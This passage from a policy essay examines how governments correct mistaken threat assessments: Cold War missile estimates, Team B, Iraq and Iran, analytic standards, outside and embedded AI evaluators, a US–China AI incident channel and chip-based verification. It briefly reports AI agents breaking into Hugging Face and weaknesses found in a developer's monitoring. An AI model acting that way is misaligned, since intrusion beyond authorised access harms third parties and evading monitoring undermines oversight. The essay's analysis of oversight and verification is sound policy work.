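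MAIM also assumes that being first would bring lasting dominance. The Lowy Institute expects Chinese developers to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence, much as other countries followed with the atomic bomb. If that is right and leaders believe it, a state has less reason to attack, and misreading a sign of a rival's progress would be less dangerous.

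## How wrong assessments are corrected

A state that fears a rival's AI project can look for better evidence before it threatens sabotage. Since 1945, governments have tried to correct their assessments in several ways, including satellites, recorded dissent, rival teams of analysts and written standards. AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies only in 2026.

### Counting weapons and judging intentions

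Corona's photographs took about a year to settle how many launchers the Soviet Union had. A government's intentions take longer to establish because they cannot be photographed. In the 2000s, inspectors regularly reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed, but American intelligence agencies took four years to conclude that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. In 2005 they still judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to build a bomb, and they reversed that judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, after receiving new intelligence.

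After 1961, analysts could use satellites to count Soviet silos while crews were still digging them, which gave a good forecast for the next year or two. Beyond that, they had to guess what Soviet leaders would order. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that analysts who had guessed far too high in 1960 then guessed too low for much of the decade.

### Dissent that few people read

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded dissents, but few of the legislators who voted on the war studied it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary. Bob Graham, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read it and later cited its dissents among his reasons for voting against the war. The public version said only that "some" specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, and did not disclose that these included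 the Department of Energy's experts.

Readers of an assessment have to decide which dissents to believe. The Army and Navy's 1960 dissent over Soviet missiles was nearly right, but the Air Force's dissent in September 1961 was wrong. Dissenters' expertise and past accuracy are a better guide to whether they are right than the fact that they disagree.

### The Team B exercise of 1976

In 1976 the US government tried a stronger form of dissent by giving outsiders the same secret files and letting them write their own assessment. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had found weaknesses in an earlier estimate. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the board in April renewed its call for an experiment in "competitive analysis". George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed. Three outside teams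 examined Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives respectively. "Team B" now usually means the strategic objectives team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

Team B's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976) argued that the CIA had relied on "hard" data about weapons and paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders wanted. It accused analysts of assuming that those leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It argued that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win such a war, and might expect some military superiority within ten years.

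The panel started from Soviet doctrine and history and read the evidence about weapons in that light. This method could expose a complacent assumption, but it also made the panel's own view hard to disprove. For example, the panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. The missile estimators of 1960 had reasoned similarly.

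Several of the panel's estimates were too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the historian Anne Cahn puts the actual number at 235. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a critical account that draws on Cahn's work, adds that Soviet military production began to stagnate in the mid-1970s, just as the panel was warning of a growing threat.

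The panel still has defenders. The historian Derek Leebaert, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concedes that it made mistakes but says Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the panel identified, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation, persist. The panel had a point about doctrine, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight a nuclear war. But planning for a war does not necessarily mean believing it can be won, and a few years later Soviet leaders were frightened of an American attack.

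The CIA's review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of the panel's criticism but found that it lacked documentation. It called the charge that analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". The Senate Intelligence Committee did not try to judge whose estimates were right. It accepted outside review in principle and found some of the B teams' technical criticisms valid, but objected that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

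That choice of members was the main flaw. People who already thought the estimates too mild were likely to say so again, so readers could learn little from their conclusion beyond the arguments behind it. Suppose the true number of bombers is 200, the official estimate is 250 and a hawkish team says 500. A reader who splits the difference gets 375, which is further from the truth than the official estimate. A fairer exercise would have included a team that thought the estimates too alarming and scored all the forecasts later.

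### Analytic standards after Iraq

Congress responded to the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate with written standards for analysts. A 2004 law set four standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issued in 2007, had eight, and its 2015 version had nine (National Intelligence University, 2024). The standards require analysts to describe how good their sources are, state their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Analysts must also explain when a judgement has changed from an earlier one, which makes it harder to lower an estimate quietly. A later ODNI amendment requires annual training in the standards.

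Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that such rules reduce error only if reviewers can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Their two controlled experiments found practical obstacles to applying the standards consistently. In a further test, 15 people scored 64 analytical reports against criteria based on the directive. Individual reviewers were not consistent enough to rely on, but their combined scores were much more reliable.

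A standard formula shows why combining scores helps. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* = 0.4, the reliability of the average rating is 0.67 with three reviewers and 0.77 with five. An agency would therefore need several people to grade each paper, which would take analysts away from other work. Van Gelder (2019) raises similar doubts about whether ODNI's rating scale is efficient and makes good use of expertise.

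None of these experiments measured accuracy. An estimate can include its sources and confidence level and still be wrong, and no study has compared similar forecasts written with and without the directive. The standards probably make mistakes easier for a reviewer to find, but there is little evidence that they prevent mistakes.

### Outside tests of AI models

Government institutes have tested AI models before release since 2024. In August that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the US institute's British counterpart had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI has also given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4.

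These tests have found things that developers missed or did not publish. AISI's simulated attacks cast doubt on OpenAI's reassuring results for Astra, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But AISI's Astra results became public more than three weeks after the release, so customers and legislators could not use them beforehand. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings that evaluators test.

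Outside reviewers may rely on evidence they cannot share, but readers can judge how much they have to take on trust if the reviewers say where they used it. Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research drew heavily on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR saw some of this evidence when it reviewed the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) marks where private evidence informed its conclusions, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

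### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By late November Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to quite different terms.

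| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access roughly equal to Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No veto on findings about risks; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
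| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| METR at OpenAI | "Agreed access" for two assessments, of alignment and monitoring | Public reporting planned |
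| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the Anthropic terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe much of the OpenAI programme, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

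METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to Amodei's promise. OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. This is a serious gap because the warnings before the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI staff whose observations did not reach the right people. OpenAI replies that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

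Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. It had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the team considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already has a joint business group. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that it had dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the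 spotlight*, 2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The OpenAI pilots had just begun by then, and Apollo's will run into 2027. Nobody can yet say whether an embedded evaluator has changed a release decision.

Unlike these contracts, an audit law such as the one in Illinois makes audits compulsory, so a developer cannot simply decline one. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy could approve a company that set its danger threshold too high. To find a wrong capability assessment, the auditor would have to repeat some of the tests or examine the raw records.

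### The US–China incident channel

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Negotiators had already discussed AI during trade talks that month, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

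The US-China channel could correct a mistake about intention. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

A phone call alone would not achieve much, because an attacker would also call the break-in an accident. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that a break-in was deliberate. If Washington would deny intent either way, its denial leaves the estimate at 20%. If Washington instead sends computer records that an innocent government could always supply but a guilty one could fake only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 2%. The governments would need to agree in advance which records to exchange,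 and some of those records would reveal how a company's models work. A government also cannot report a break-in it does not know about, and OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert about a week after the Hugging Face break-in.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The account did not settle either point.

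Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By late November, the two countries had promised to communicate and had reportedly reached this understanding, but there was no public sign of a working channel.

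### Verification and the risk of revealing strength

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question with a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which were arranged differently in the two missiles.

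No comparable instrument can measure what an AI model might do. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing so do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's forces.

Inspectors could instead check the hardware. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the saved copies matched the developer's declared training. If a share *f* of the chips is doing forbidden work, a sample of *n* chips has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> of including at least one of them. With *f* = 1%, a sample of 300 chips has a 95%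 chance of including one, however many chips the country has. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a hidden data centre would defeat this method. A new algorithm that needed few chips would also defeat it.

The main objection to openness is that revealing strength can provoke a race. In some race models, rivals who learn that they are nearly equal take more risks than rivals who do not know. Revealing weakness can also be dangerous, since a government caught bluffing may hurry to acquire the capability it claimed to have.

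A well-designed inspection can avoid part of this problem by checking only a narrow fact. The neutron detector showed whether a missile was legal without revealing the missile's accuracy. Inspectors could similarly confirm that nobody was training a model above an agreed size, and they would not have to publish test scores or rank the two countries. But they would still learn where the data centres were, so a government that feared sabotage might refuse the inspection.

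### Why decisions outlast estimates

Correcting an estimate and changing the decision based on it are separate steps, and the second can take much longer. The first interval in the table runs from an early or prominent statement of the mistake to the evidence that largely settled it.

| Mistake | Time to correct the estimate | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb programme overestimated | 29 months, to November 1944 | The United States finished the bomb and used it on Japan |
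| Soviet missiles overestimated | 45 months, to September 1961 | The planned American missile force grew by more than half |
| Iraq's weapons overestimated | About two years, to autumn 2004 | The invasion had already happened; American troops stayed until 2011 |
| Patriot's success rate overestimated | About a year, to 1992 | The Army changed its training only after the losses of 2003 |
| Soviet atomic programme underestimated | 14 months, to September 1949 | Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb four months later |
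| Ukraine's army underestimated | About two months, to early April 2022 | The first American howitzers arrived within weeks |

In these cases, governments responded faster when they learned that they had underestimated someone than when they learned that they had overestimated someone. Six well-known failures cannot establish a rule, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Responding to a newly discovered danger requires new spending, which somebody usually wants, while responding to news that a danger is small means cancelling something, and the people who would lose from the cancellation know they would.

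Continuing may even be sensible once most of the money is spent. Suppose a weapon costs 100 and is worth only 20 under the corrected estimate. If 70 is already spent and breaking the contracts would cost 15, finishing means paying another 30 for something worth 20, a net loss of 10, while cancelling loses 15. Correcting the estimate before the government signs the contracts therefore saves far more than correcting it later.

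This calculation leaves out career pressure. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide $20 million between two parts of a company. Students whose own earlier choice had done badly gave it about $13 million, while those who took over someone else's failing choice gave it about $9 million. The students had no jobs or reputations at risk. An official who has defended a programme to Congress has more reason to persist, so a successor may find it easier to accept a correction.

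Secrecy slows the change as well, because people who could object to a programme may not know that its justification no longer holds. It also protects an official who does know, since nobody outside can ask why the work continues.

Proving that a threat is absent is hard even for an honest investigator. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a secret weapons site, then searches 80% of the places where it could be and finds nothing. The probability falls only to 17%. If the government acts on any probability above 5%, it would have to search about 95% of those places before it could stand down. A rival that keeps inspectors out of the last few sites, as Iran has, can keep the search from reaching that level.

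The 2007 estimate on Iran shows that a correction can still change policy. President Bush wrote in *Decision Points* (2010) that the estimate constrained him on military action, because he could not explain attacking a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. He had not yet ordered an attack, and the agencies had published their main conclusions, so he would have had to dispute them publicly. Sanctions continued because they also concerned uranium enrichment, which Iran had not stopped.

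Officials can make a programme easier to change later by writing down at the start which finding would end it and when they will look for that finding. In 1944, Groves instead set a condition that no finding from outside Germany could meet.
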